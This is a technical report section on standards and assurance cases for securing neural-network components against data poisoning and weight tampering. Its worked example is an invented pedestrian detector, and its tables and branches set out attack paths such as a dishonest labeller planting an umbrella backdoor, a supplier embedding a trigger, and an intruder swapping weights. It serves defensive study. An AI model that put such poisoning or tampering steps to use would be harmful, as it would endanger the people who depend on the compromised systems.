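Several of these rules apply to a single industry. In road transport, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in vehicles, UL 4600 covers the safety of self-driving products, and UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for vehicle type approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes guidance for medical device makers, and ISO/TS 81001-2-1 covers assurance cases for health software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed rules for AI in aviation, and two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, have worked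 together on a process for developing such AI. CLC/TS 50701 applies to railways.

Four more documents apply across industries: Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, the draft European standard prEN 18282, a baseline from the standards body ETSI, and ISO/IEC 27090.

| Document | Status | Requires an assurance case? | Names poisoning or model tampering? | Says what evidence is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
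| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, 2024 | Yes, for safety | Treats training data mainly as a safety matter | No fixed level |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary, since 2020 | Yes, for safety | Treats training data mainly as a safety matter | Lists topics, no pass mark |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where adopted, since 2021 | No | Manipulated software and updates, not training data | Authority decides |
| UN guidelines on automated driving | Guidelines, 2024 | Yes, for safety | Mostly leaves security to other rules | No fixed level |
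| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Recommendations | No | Mainly conventional threats | Lists documents and tests |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled software | Issued as a draft, 2025 | No | Data poisoning | No |
| ISO/TS 81001-2-1 | Voluntary, 2025 | Yes, its main subject | Covers health software in general | Left to each case |
| EASA proposals | Proposed, 2025 | No | Security threats specific to machine learning | Objectives, with ways to meet them |
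| SAE and EUROCAE standard | Joint industry project | No, sets out a process | Mainly safety | Objectives for the process |
| CLC/TS 50701 | Voluntary, since 2021 | Yes, for security | No | Requirements for each security level |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Law, applies from 2027 and 2028 | No | Poisoned data and pre-trained components | No |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, enquiry closed July 2026 | Not mentioned in its published scope | Poisoned data and pre-trained components | Promises criteria |
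| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted December 2025 | No | Data poisoning | No |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance, October 2026 | No | Data and model poisoning | No |

A voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice if a customer writes it into a contract.

### Where developers have to write an argument

UL 4600 requires the developer to write a safety case, which an independent assessor must review. The standard lists many topics the case must consider, including machine learning, but it sets no pass mark for road tests. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires an argument that the AI in a vehicle is safe, with evidence about its data, design and tests.

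Both standards include training data in the case, so a reviewer could use either one to demand a claim about poisoned data. But they mainly address unintended harm, such as a network failing in snow because its dataset has too few winter pictures. Evidence that a dataset represents road conditions well does not rule out deliberate mislabelling by a contractor.

The UN regulates vehicle security and safety separately. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer has to show the approval authority that it manages cybersecurity properly, has assessed the risks to the vehicle type and has tested its countermeasures. An annex lists threats to consider, including manipulated software and compromised updates. These would cover an intruder who replaces the weight file on an update server, but the annex has no entry for training data. The regulation doesn't require an assurance case, although a manufacturer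 can support its application with the one it writes under ISO/SAE 21434.

The UN's guidelines on automated driving call for a safety case for the whole driving system. A manufacturer could therefore write separate security and safety cases, and neither might contain a claim about who supplied the training images.

CLC/TS 50701 requires the supplier of a railway system to prepare a case for security itself, called a "cybersecurity case", before the operator accepts the system. IEC 63452, the international standard intended to succeed it, keeps this idea. The requirements come largely from IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems that defines levels of protection by the attacker's skill and resources. An author can therefore say quite precisely which countermeasures a given level needs, but these are conventional measures, such as access control and separated networks.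 A neural network that reads railway signals could run on a system that meets every requirement and still have a backdoor from its training data.

### Medicine and aviation

American law requires makers of connected medical devices to provide "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity, which is not the same as an assurance case. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends a threat model, a risk assessment, a list of software components and test reports. In 2014 the agency recommended safety assurance cases for infusion pumps, but it does not expect them for devices in general. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled software names data poisoning as a threat but does not recommend an assurance case either.

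ISO/TS 81001-2-1 fills part of this gap by explaining how to use assurance cases for the safety and security of health software. A developer could combine it with the FDA's list of threats to write a claim about poisoning. The specification would help structure the argument, but the developer would still have to decide whether evidence such as a filter report is strong enough to support the claim.

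EASA proposes objectives for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that a developer has controlled a network's data, training and testing. Applicants also have to consider security threats that machine learning introduces, including threats to datasets. The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard likewise describes a development process. This approach is closer to the prescriptive assurance that MITRE contrasts with goal-oriented assurance. An applicant shows that it has met each objective but need not argue separately that the objectives together are enough to stop an attacker.

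### The attacks that the AI Act names

The AI Act places its strictest product requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires these systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws.

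The Act describes model poisoning as an attack on pre-trained components used in training. If a manufacturer fine-tunes downloaded weights, an attack on those weights clearly fits the description. If it buys a finished network and installs it unchanged, a literal reader could object that the manufacturer did not use the weights in training. The description also leaves out replacing the released file and flipping bits in memory, which are both forms of weight tampering.

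The general duty to withstand third parties would cover both of these when an outsider carries them out by exploiting a vulnerability. Whether the duty covers a supplier who plants a backdoor in a network they were hired to train is less clear, since they had permission to set the weights. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

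Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't require an assurance case or specify what evidence is enough. Cybersecurity measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks, and the developer makes the first judgement about which measures are suitable. Another paragraph of the article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't mention cybersecurity.

Developers have some freedom in how they comply. According to *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the proposed Act by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system. A developer could therefore count measures outside the network, such as an independent monitor that limits the harm from a wrong reading.

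### Which products have to comply, and when

The EU has postponed these duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites delays in preparing standards and appointing national authorities. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as some facial recognition systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

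Many of the products in the second group fall outside Article 15. An annex to the Act divides the product laws into two sections. Products in Section A, such as medical devices, must meet Article 15 directly. Cars, aircraft and railways are in Section B, where the Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the industry's own laws. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, a law firm's edition of the Act's final provisions, includes the amendments that place this duty in the vehicle laws. The amendments have applied since 27 July 2026, but they don't require the maker of a road-sign network to do anything about poisoning until the Commission writes such rules.

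The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B as well, but the European Parliament and Council set a deadline for machinery. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot may therefore face an explicit EU rule on poisoning before a car does. The Commission can also relax individual requirements for Section A products if another EU law already gives equivalent protection.

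A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore buy a new scanner in 2030 whose neural network never had to comply with Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

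### A file with the parts of a case

A company with a high-risk system also has to prepare a technical file for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, from the same online edition, lists its contents, and many of them would be useful in a security case:

- any pre-trained systems that the developer used, and how it changed them;
- the provenance of the training data, with the methods of labelling and cleaning;
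- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
- test logs and reports, which the people responsible have dated and signed;
- the system for managing risks;
- the "cybersecurity measures put in place".

The file does not have to connect these items. A developer could list a data filter under cybersecurity measures and attach a test report showing 95% accuracy, without stating which attacks the filter stops or whether the test images contained triggers. In an assurance case, the developer would have to explain how each record supports a claim about poisoning.

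Two items come closer to an argument. The developer has to explain why its performance metrics suit the system. This resembles a confidence claim, but it concerns performance in general. A developer that doesn't apply the official European standards also has to describe in detail how it meets the Act's requirements. That description could be an assurance case, but an ordinary report could also satisfy the wording.

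### The European standard meant to support Article 15

European standards could eventually define what evidence is sufficient. The European Commission says developers who follow an official "harmonised standard" will benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities will start by assuming the system complies. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline for delivering these standards.

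The draft standard for cybersecurity is prEN 18282. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, published an English version of the draft in May 2026 and invited comments until 15 July. The scope in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, repeats the attacks in Article 15(5) almost word for word, including the narrow description of model poisoning. It does not mention an assurance case.

The document does go further than the Act in one respect. According to DIN, it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a countermeasure adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. Such criteria could serve as the standard of proof for a confidence claim, but they would be hard to write for poisoning, because filter results hold only for the attacks tested and developers of large networks can rarely get useful poisoning certificates.

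The draft also covers only AI-specific cybersecurity, as DIN notes, and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other documents. The draft and those documents could both omit weights in memory, as the threat catalogues can.

The final text of prEN 18282 may leave known problems unresolved. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have adopted a temporary procedure that lets delayed AI standards skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, the published standard might keep a criterion that a reviewer objected to as too weak in July 2026.

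### What ETSI and ISO add

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) became a European standard in December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. It requires much of what an asset-driven case needs. Developers have to keep an inventory of their assets and the dependencies between them, analyse threats, control access to data and models, and keep an audit trail. The standard only recommends including data poisoning in the threat analysis, using "should" instead of "shall".

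The ETSI standard requires developers to document where they obtained public training data and how they used it, because ETSI accepts that they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the time of collection. Like other provenance records, these would help a developer trace a reported attack but would not show that the dataset was clean. Without a hash, they also would not identify the exact file.

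ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can check their authenticity. But the standard doesn't require developers to sign the hashes, so the check fails against an intruder who can replace both the file and its hash. The standard also requires companies to repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use. This may expose a faulty model, but passing the evaluations is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

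The standard does require a written justification when a company uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model. The company must also carry out a risk assessment and put mitigating controls in place. ETSI's example of an acceptable justification is that no other supplier existed. That explains why the company bought the model, but gives no reason to believe it is secure. In an assurance case, it would justify a design choice, and the claim about backdoors would still need separate evidence.

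ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, aims to inform organisations about AI-specific threats, their consequences, and how to detect and mitigate them, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute. The standard therefore guides developers but doesn't require an assurance case. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, including data and model poisoning, and says each gets about a page of advice.

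An annex that links attacks to assets and to stages of a system's life cycle could help an author check a completeness claim. The commentary also criticises the standard for largely disregarding insiders, so an author who relied on the standard alone might overlook a dishonest employee with access to the labels.

### Exceptions

No document in the table clearly requires an assurance case that includes a claim about poisoning. ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 come closest among the rules that require an argument, because their safety cases must cover training data. A developer who treats an attacker as one possible cause of bad data could include poisoning in that part of the case, although poisoning would need different evidence from accidental errors. Among the rules that deal with AI-specific attacks, EASA's proposals come closest to explaining what a developer must demonstrate.

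From August 2028, a company that sells a new high-risk medical device in the EU will have to take appropriate measures against poisoning under Article 15(5), and it can use ISO/TS 81001-2-1 to organise the evidence as an assurance case. A car maker already writes a security case under ISO/SAE 21434 and can add training data and weights to its list of assets. Neither company has to include an argument about poisoning in its case, and one that does would have to set its own standard for the evidence.

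## What does a security case for a neural-network component look like?

Safety engineers already write assurance cases for neural networks, and a security team can borrow much of their structure. One method comes from the University of York and has the name AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

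1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into targets that they can measure on a network.
3. **Data.** They specify the data they need and check that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** They train several networks, log the reasons for their decisions and choose one network.
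5. **Verification.** Other people test that network on data the developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network on its final hardware, test the whole system and monitor it in use.

Each stage ends with an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation, which the developers fill in with their own details. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through the stages for a road-sign detector in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. In the first stage, they require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the camera frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. In the last stage, they compress the weights and repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware.

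AMLAS does not address most security questions. Hawkins and colleagues treat a security requirement as a safety requirement only if it affects how safety-critical the network's output is. They also mention "adversarial behaviours" as a possible source of bad inputs after deployment, a description that fits adversarial examples better than poisoning.

The evidence in the road-sign example addresses honest mistakes. Paterson and colleagues support the accuracy of the labels with staff training and a random sample, but a labeller who falsifies only a few pictures could easily go undetected. They also suggest starting from weights that an autonomous truck has already used, because the truck met similar driving scenes. That is a reason to expect good performance, but it doesn't show whether somebody altered the weights. The AMLAS rule that developers never see the verification data does help against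 attackers, because a dishonest developer can't easily prepare a network for unseen data.

### The SMIRK safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They published the system, its training data and a complete safety case for its neural-network component. SMIRK operates in simple conditions: rural roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still needed all 34 of the documents, datasets and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

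The case covers two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, though the driver can still brake. It may also brake when it shouldn't, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting that. Borg and colleagues therefore limit both kinds of error. Within 50 metres, for example, the component must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians.

Borg and colleagues do not discuss security because the safety standard they followed, ISO 21448, excludes deliberate attacks. Some of their records would still be useful in a security case. Scripts generate all the images and labels in the simulator, so a second team could run the scripts on another computer and compare the results. The comparison would reveal later changes to the files, but not changes to the scripts or the simulator, since these would affect both runs in the same way.

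Using a simulator also prevents outsiders from poisoning the data by staging scenes in front of a camera car. But the simulator's catalogue gives SMIRK only eight human figures and five simple shapes, so the tests can never include a trigger that isn't in the catalogue, such as a particular umbrella.

### An illustrative case for a pedestrian detector

The following example uses an invented product. A car has a camera, a radar and emergency brakes that work at up to 70 km/h. The manufacturer's camera cars have taken 200,000 street pictures, and two contractors label them. The manufacturer buys pre-trained weights from a supplier, fine-tunes them on these pictures and compresses the result for the car's computer.

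The top claim is that the pedestrian detector is acceptably secure. Its context describes the attackers as criminals with moderate resources, who may include a dishonest employee at a contractor or supplier, but not a nation state. The strategy is to argue over the assets. Three of them have branches:

| Step | Training data and labels | Supplier's weights | Weights in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
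| Security goal | The pictures and labels teach the detector nothing that the company would reject | The supplier's weights bring no hidden behaviour into the detector | The car uses only the approved weights |
| Damage scenario | The car hits a pedestrian with a certain umbrella | The car brakes hard for nothing, and the van behind hits it | A whole fleet stops detecting pedestrians |
| Threat scenario | A labeller marks people with that umbrella as background | An employee of the supplier plants a backdoor | An intruder replaces the weight file or alters the weights in memory |
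| Attack path | The false labels pass the checks and enter training, and somebody later carries the umbrella | The backdoor is in the file before the supplier signs it, survives fine-tuning and responds to a sticker on the vehicle ahead | The intruder takes over the update server, or enters through the navigation unit and disturbs the memory |
| Countermeasures | Two labellers for every picture, signed records, a data filter | Signature check, backdoor inspection, fine-tuning on the company's own pictures | Signature and version checks, secure boot, a separate computer, repeated hash checks |

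The claim that this top-level split is complete is false, because the test sets, training code and checkpoints have no branches yet. The author would have to mark them as undeveloped.

### The branch for training data and labels

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The training files are the ones that the camera cars and named labellers delivered | Signed hashes, checked when training starts | Supported |
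| A labeller acting alone cannot get a false label into the training set | Log of the double labelling, and a trial in which a member of staff submitted false labels | Supported |
| The false labels and staged scenes that remain are too few to install a backdoor | Filter report | Open |
| Completeness: the company has listed everybody who can write or change a label | Review of accounts and labelling software | Partly supported |
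| Confidence: the filter report is strong enough, even for attackers who know the filter | Tests with attacks that the company's own engineers devised | Open |

Double labelling makes it possible to quantify part of the problem. Suppose each contractor has 100 labellers, one of whom is dishonest, and a program assigns the pictures at random. Both dishonest labellers receive the same picture in one case out of 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100), so they share about 20 of the 200,000 pictures. If one picture in 100 shows the umbrella, the expected number they can falsify together is 0.2.

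The company also needs somebody to decide when the two labels differ, and that person can undo most of this protection. Suppose one dishonest labeller handles 2,000 pictures, about 20 of which show the umbrella. He marks the people in those 20 as background, the honest labeller disagrees, and the pictures go to the person who settles disputes. If that person is his accomplice, they can falsify all 20 pictures, which is 100 times as many as the two labellers could. A review that covers only the labellers would miss this path, so the completeness claim has to cover everybody who can change a label at any stage.

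The third claim would remain open even if the company knew that only 20 pictures could be false, because it would also need a poisoning certificate to show that 20 are too few to do harm. The voting method that Levine and Feizi tested certifies a choice between classes, so engineers would have to adapt it to a network that also draws boxes around people.

### The branch for the supplier's weights

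| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The company received the file that the supplier signed | Record of the signature check | Supported |
| No outsider has put a backdoor into the weights by poisoning the supplier's data | Inspection report | Partly supported |
| The supplier and its staff have not planted a backdoor | Inspection report, and the supplier's statement | Open |
| Completeness: nobody else could have shaped the weights | The supplier's list of its own sources | Open |
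| Confidence: the inspection would find a backdoor of a known kind | Results on detectors in which the engineers planted backdoors themselves | Partly supported |

The security case uses the inspection report as evidence against two kinds of attacker. The report is stronger evidence against an attack by an outsider who can only poison data than against one by a skilled supplier who controls the whole training process, because the outsider is more likely to leave traces. The supplier's statement adds little, since a dishonest employee would not have told management what they had done.

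The claim that the list of sources is complete remains open because the supplier may have started from somebody else's weights. If it did, the company has a second supplier that it has never dealt with, and perhaps a third. The list helps only if the company can check it.

The company could remove the branch by training its own network from scratch, but 200,000 pictures might not be enough. If the company bought more, the open claim would move to the branch for training data.

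### The branch for the weights in the car

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The car installs only the current file that the release team signed | Tests with one altered bit, an old version and an unknown key | Supported |
| The weights match that file when the car starts | Test of secure boot with an altered weight file | Supported |
| Programs on other units cannot alter the weights in memory | Design review of the separate computer | Partly supported |
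| Altered weights cannot influence the brakes for more than two seconds | Timed tests in which engineers change weights in memory | Partly supported |
| Completeness: an intruder has no other way to reach the weights | Report from outside specialists who tried to break in | Partly supported |
| Confidence: the tests apply to the cars on sale | Hardware and software versions recorded in each report | Supported |

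This is the strongest branch, but the two partly supported claims about memory depend on the hardware and on the attacks published so far. The time limit also doesn't hold against an attacker who restores the weights before each check.

The top claim needs all three branches, so the open claims in the other branches leave it open despite this evidence. The author could weaken it to a claim about the car's weights alone, which would be honest but of little use to a buyer. Looking outside the network would be more useful.

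### What the rest of the car can do

In AMLAS, engineers can give a network less demanding safety requirements if a conventional component provides a backup. Similarly, in a security case, they can use the car's design to argue that a backdoor in the detector cannot by itself cause a serious accident, instead of claiming that the detector contains no backdoor.

In SMIRK, the decision to brake depends on how several components work together. The radar detects an object and calculates how soon the car would reach it. If that is less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the system applies an anomaly detector, which rejects images that don't resemble the training data, and a set of simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground. The car brakes only if the confidence of the combined result is high enough.

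This arrangement works well against ghost braking. A backdoor that makes the network detect a pedestrian on an empty road doesn't make the car brake, because the radar detects nothing there. Neither does a sticker on a van driving ahead at the same speed, because the car isn't about to hit the van. But if a backdoor hides a real pedestrian from the network, the sequence stops there and the car doesn't brake. The anomaly detector and the rules can't catch this, because they run on a picture only after the network has detected a person in it.

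Letting the radar brake by itself would solve that problem and create another. SMIRK's radar detects objects but doesn't identify them, so the car would also brake hard for traffic cones. A compromise is to limit what each part may do alone:

| Braking rule | Backdoor hides a real pedestrian | Backdoor invents a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar must agree | No braking | No braking unless the radar also reports an imminent collision |
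| Either one may brake hard | The radar can still stop the car | Hard braking for nothing |
| Radar alone brakes gently; both together brake hard | Gentle braking | No braking unless the radar also reports an imminent collision |

Braking gently is a compromise that protects people whom the radar detects early but does less for those who appear suddenly. A car at 70 km/h travels 19.4 metres per second, so four seconds' warning gives it 78 metres. Its stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed and *a* is the rate of braking. At a gentle 3 m/s² that is 63 metres, so the car stops in time even though the camera network detects nobody. If the pedestrian steps out only two seconds ahead, the gently braking car still hits them at about 43 km/h, whereas hard braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it within 24 metres. These figures ignore the delay before the brakes take effect.

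The design also lets engineers run a simple test without finding a backdoor or guessing its trigger. They disconnect the network and send the brake controller false outputs, first "nobody" every time, then "pedestrian" every time, then rapid changes between the two. If the car stays within its limits, no backdoor that produces those outputs can make it exceed them. The test has to cover everything the controller receives from the network, including the position of each pedestrian.

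This supports the claim that a backdoor cannot stop the car from braking for an object that the radar reports four seconds ahead. It only partly supports the wider claim about pedestrians, because the radar may detect a small child late or lose a person among parked cars. The engineers also have to measure how often the radar triggers braking for harmless objects. That may be rare on an empty country road, but in a city it could annoy drivers so much that they switch the system off.

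### Monitors and a safe fallback

A monitor is a separate program or device that watches the component and reacts when something looks wrong. Hawkins and colleagues require the deployment argument to show that the system detects dangerous behaviour and that its response is acceptable. An attacker can defeat a monitor that works well against ordinary errors, so the security case needs its own evidence for both detection and response.

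In one of their examples, a pedestrian detector must be 80% accurate but can't achieve this on every frame, so the system takes the majority result from several consecutive frames. If a detector is right on 80% of single frames and its errors are independent, the majority of five frames will be right 94% of the time. But a person with the umbrella carries it in all five frames, so if the backdoor works on one frame, it will probably work on the others, and the vote adds almost no protection.

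A monitor for hidden pedestrians could instead compare the network's camera detections with the radar's. If the radar detects an object on a collision course in clear daylight and the network repeatedly detects nothing, the monitor records the disagreement and alerts the driver. Many disagreements will have harmless causes, such as a cardboard box on the road. But the company can investigate the stored pictures, and if a number of them show the same umbrella, that would be a strong hint that the umbrella is causing the network to miss pedestrians.

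The monitor also needs a safe fallback, which is hard to define for an emergency brake because both braking and not braking can kill. SMIRK does not brake when it receives a strange picture, which helps avoid ghost braking but is dangerous if somebody is standing in the road. In the invented car, the brake controller could respond to a failed weight check by ignoring the camera network, keeping the gentle radar braking and warning the driver.

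An intruder could set off that alarm to prevent the car from braking hard, so the author also needs a claim about availability. Hawkins and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automatic system. The driver is the last resort, but one who has come to trust the brakes may react late.

### Testing the claim of independence

All these measures depend on the backup being unaffected by whatever corrupts the camera network. In their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use the term "side claim" for a claim that justifies a step in the argument. "The two channels fail independently" is a side claim, and people writing a security case can easily leave it out.

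Suppose the manufacturer adds a second camera network to check the first. Each misses one pedestrian in 100, so if the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 times. But the manufacturer trained both networks on the same pictures, in which a labeller had marked people with the umbrella as background. If the backdoor works on 90% of such people in each network, both networks miss at least 80% of them (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), even if their other errors are independent. Using a different type of network for the second one may not help, because both networks learn the same rule from the false labels.

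Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe it is false. The shared labels undercut the claim of independence. To look for a rebuttal, engineers could put their own backdoor into a copy of the training data, train both networks on it and count how often one trigger defeats both. If it often does, the claim is false. Otherwise, the reason for doubt remains, because the result applies only to that trigger and that pair of networks.

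The author can also list what the channels have in common:

| Possible common cause | Second camera network | Radar with conventional software |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and labels | Shared, unless the company collects a second set with other labellers | Not used |
| Supplier's weights | Shared if both networks start from the same file | Not used |
| A trigger that people can see | Visible to both | A printed pattern has little effect |
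| Update server and signing key | Shared, unless the company separates them | Shared, unless the company separates them |
| Computer and memory | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |

The radar does much better than the second camera, but only if the company also addresses the last two rows. Otherwise, an intruder with the signing key could send altered software to both channels in a single update. The claim of independence is therefore partly supported for the radar and unresolved for a second network trained on the same labels.

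SMIRK's anomaly detector has a similar weakness. It compares each picture with the training data, so if that data includes the poisoned pictures, the detector may not flag the trigger as an anomaly.

Independence can also disappear after release. Suppose the engineers later replace the radar software with a neural network and, to save money, use the camera network's outputs to label the radar recordings. Wherever a person carries the umbrella, the camera network outputs "nobody", so the radar recording gets that label too. The new radar network might then learn to output "nobody" when it detects whatever those people have in common on radar, perhaps the metal frame of the umbrella. The backdoor would have spread to the backup without further action by the attacker.

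### How the security case feeds the safety case

The manufacturer also has a safety case, which has to show that the car brakes for pedestrians and rarely brakes for anything else. Its figures depend on the security case. If the detector misses 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres in tests on pictures without a trigger, it may still miss somebody carrying the umbrella almost every time. The safety team can therefore use the 7% figure only with a claim that triggers are absent or that the rest of the car can cope with them.

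The three branches fit into different AMLAS stages. The branch for training data supports the data argument in stage 3, because a false label is inaccurate whatever the motive. The branch for the supplier's weights supports the learning argument in stage 4, where the developers justify how they created the network. The branch for the weights in the car supports stage 6, where the engineers argue that the network still meets its requirements after installation.

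Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, advise against writing a single case for both safety and security. They argue that combined methods often require specialists from both fields to work through the analysis together, but security teams tend to be small and can't attend every meeting. Security patches may also arrive faster than the two teams could repeat a joint analysis. Finally, safety engineers value openness, while security engineers may regard secrecy as a legitimate protection.

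Johnson and Kelly propose that the safety and security teams keep separate processes and arguments but exchange information at agreed points. Both arguments follow the same basic principles so that each team can understand the other's. The teams also store their records in a linked model. When the security team changes a vulnerability record, the related hazard records have to change too.

Suppose researchers publish a new attack on the type of memory that holds the weights in the invented car. The security team would change the status of one claim from "partly supported" to "open". Because that claim is linked to the missed-pedestrian hazard, the safety team would then have to decide whether the radar and the two-second check are still enough. The safety team also has to tell the security team about its own changes. If it allows the radar to trigger braking by itself, an attacker could slow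 down the car with false radar echoes, so the security team would have to add the radar signal to its list of assets.

The safety case should state the status of each claim it takes from the security case. The safety team can rely on a supported claim, and on a partly supported one within its limits, such as the two-second limit. It can use an open claim only as an explicit assumption. If the entry for the training data reads only "see the security case", a reader may think the absence of backdoors has been proven when it hasn't.

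Secrecy makes it harder for the safety and security teams to exchange information. Johnson and Kelly point out that attackers can use a transparent safety argument to find a system's weaknesses, and their framework includes steps for restricting what the teams share. For instance, the security team might withhold the settings of its data filter, but the safety team still has to know which hazard the filter concerns and that the claim about the filter is unresolved.

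Johnson and Kelly propose the framework but present no case study of it in use. It also depends on someone making the right links between the two cases. If nobody connected the labelling contractors with the missed-pedestrian hazard, a report about a dishonest labeller would stay with the security team. Each case therefore needs a claim that its links to the other are complete. The teams could test that claim by inventing such a report and checking whether it reaches the people who decide about the brakes.

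## How much confidence does the case earn, and does it survive retraining?

The security case for the pedestrian detector marks each claim as "supported", "partly supported" or "open". These are the author's judgements, and the author usually works for the company that wants to sell the car, so other people have to try to prove the judgements wrong. They have to repeat some of this work whenever the company retrains the network, because the evidence may describe weights that the car no longer uses.

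### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. People who use Goal Structuring Notation generally call it an assurance deficit. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) compares defeaters to hazards. Reviewers can search an argument for ways it could be wrong, just as engineers search a design for ways it could cause harm.

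To test whether smaller claims are enough to support a larger one, Rushby suggests imagining a situation in which the larger claim is false, then checking that at least one of the smaller claims rules it out. For example, the claim that a car uses only approved weights might depend on claims about updates, start-up and memory. A reviewer could imagine a mechanic loading unapproved weights through a workshop tool while the car is running. If none of the smaller claims rules this out, the author of the case has to add one that does.

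When evidence supports a claim directly, the reviewer imagines a faulty product that would pass the check. For example, if the evidence that a road-sign network contains no backdoor is a test report, the reviewer can consider the backdoored networks that Gu and colleagues trained, which would pass the test.

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield of Adelard later made defeaters central to a method they call Assurance 2.0. As *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains, the case's author first builds a sound argument for the claim. An analyst then looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them. Finally, somebody has to decide whether to accept the doubts that remain.

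The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), recommends keeping the defeaters and their treatment in the case itself. Confidence should depend on how many potential defeaters the developers have dealt with and how serious those were. It also treats the argument as an approximation to a deductive proof, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Authors can avoid some common errors of reasoning by building the argument from ready-made blocks.

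*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to the most capable AI systems and describes how an upheld defeater affects a claim. An "exploratory" defeater, which is a doubt about the claim, leaves it unsupported, while an "exact" defeater, which is the opposite of the claim, makes it false. Suppose a reviewer suspects that one of two labelling contractors can edit the other's labels. If nobody can rule this out, the claim that a single labeller cannot falsify a picture is unsupported. If an engineer logs in as one contractor and changes both labels, the claim is false.

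Any assurance case for a neural network will leave some doubts. For instance, a better inspection report may not settle whether a skilled supplier planted a backdoor. Under Assurance 2.0, the people responsible would have to accept this doubt openly or change the design so that the doubt matters less.

Reviewers who search for defeaters can't tell from the search whether they have found them all. Rushby also objects to making defeaters the main subject of a case, because reviewers need a detailed argument in the system's favour to formulate the most revealing ones, which concern how the system is supposed to work.

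### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod review

The Nimrod safety case, which Haddon-Cave reviewed after the aircraft crashed, is the standard example of one that nobody challenged properly. According to Rushby, Haddon-Cave found that safety cases were often "compliance-only exercises" that provided only "paper safety". SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) quotes his complaint that they tend to "give the answer that the customer or designer wants". He warned authors against looking for evidence to support that answer instead of analysing the risks.

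Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. SCSC lists several related biases that could easily affect a case for a neural network. People examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence, so a developer might accept a clean inspection report without question but dismiss an alarm as a harmless quirk of the network. People also tend to prefer old evidence to new, so an author who has spent two years on a case may be slow to admit that a newly published attack has undermined it.

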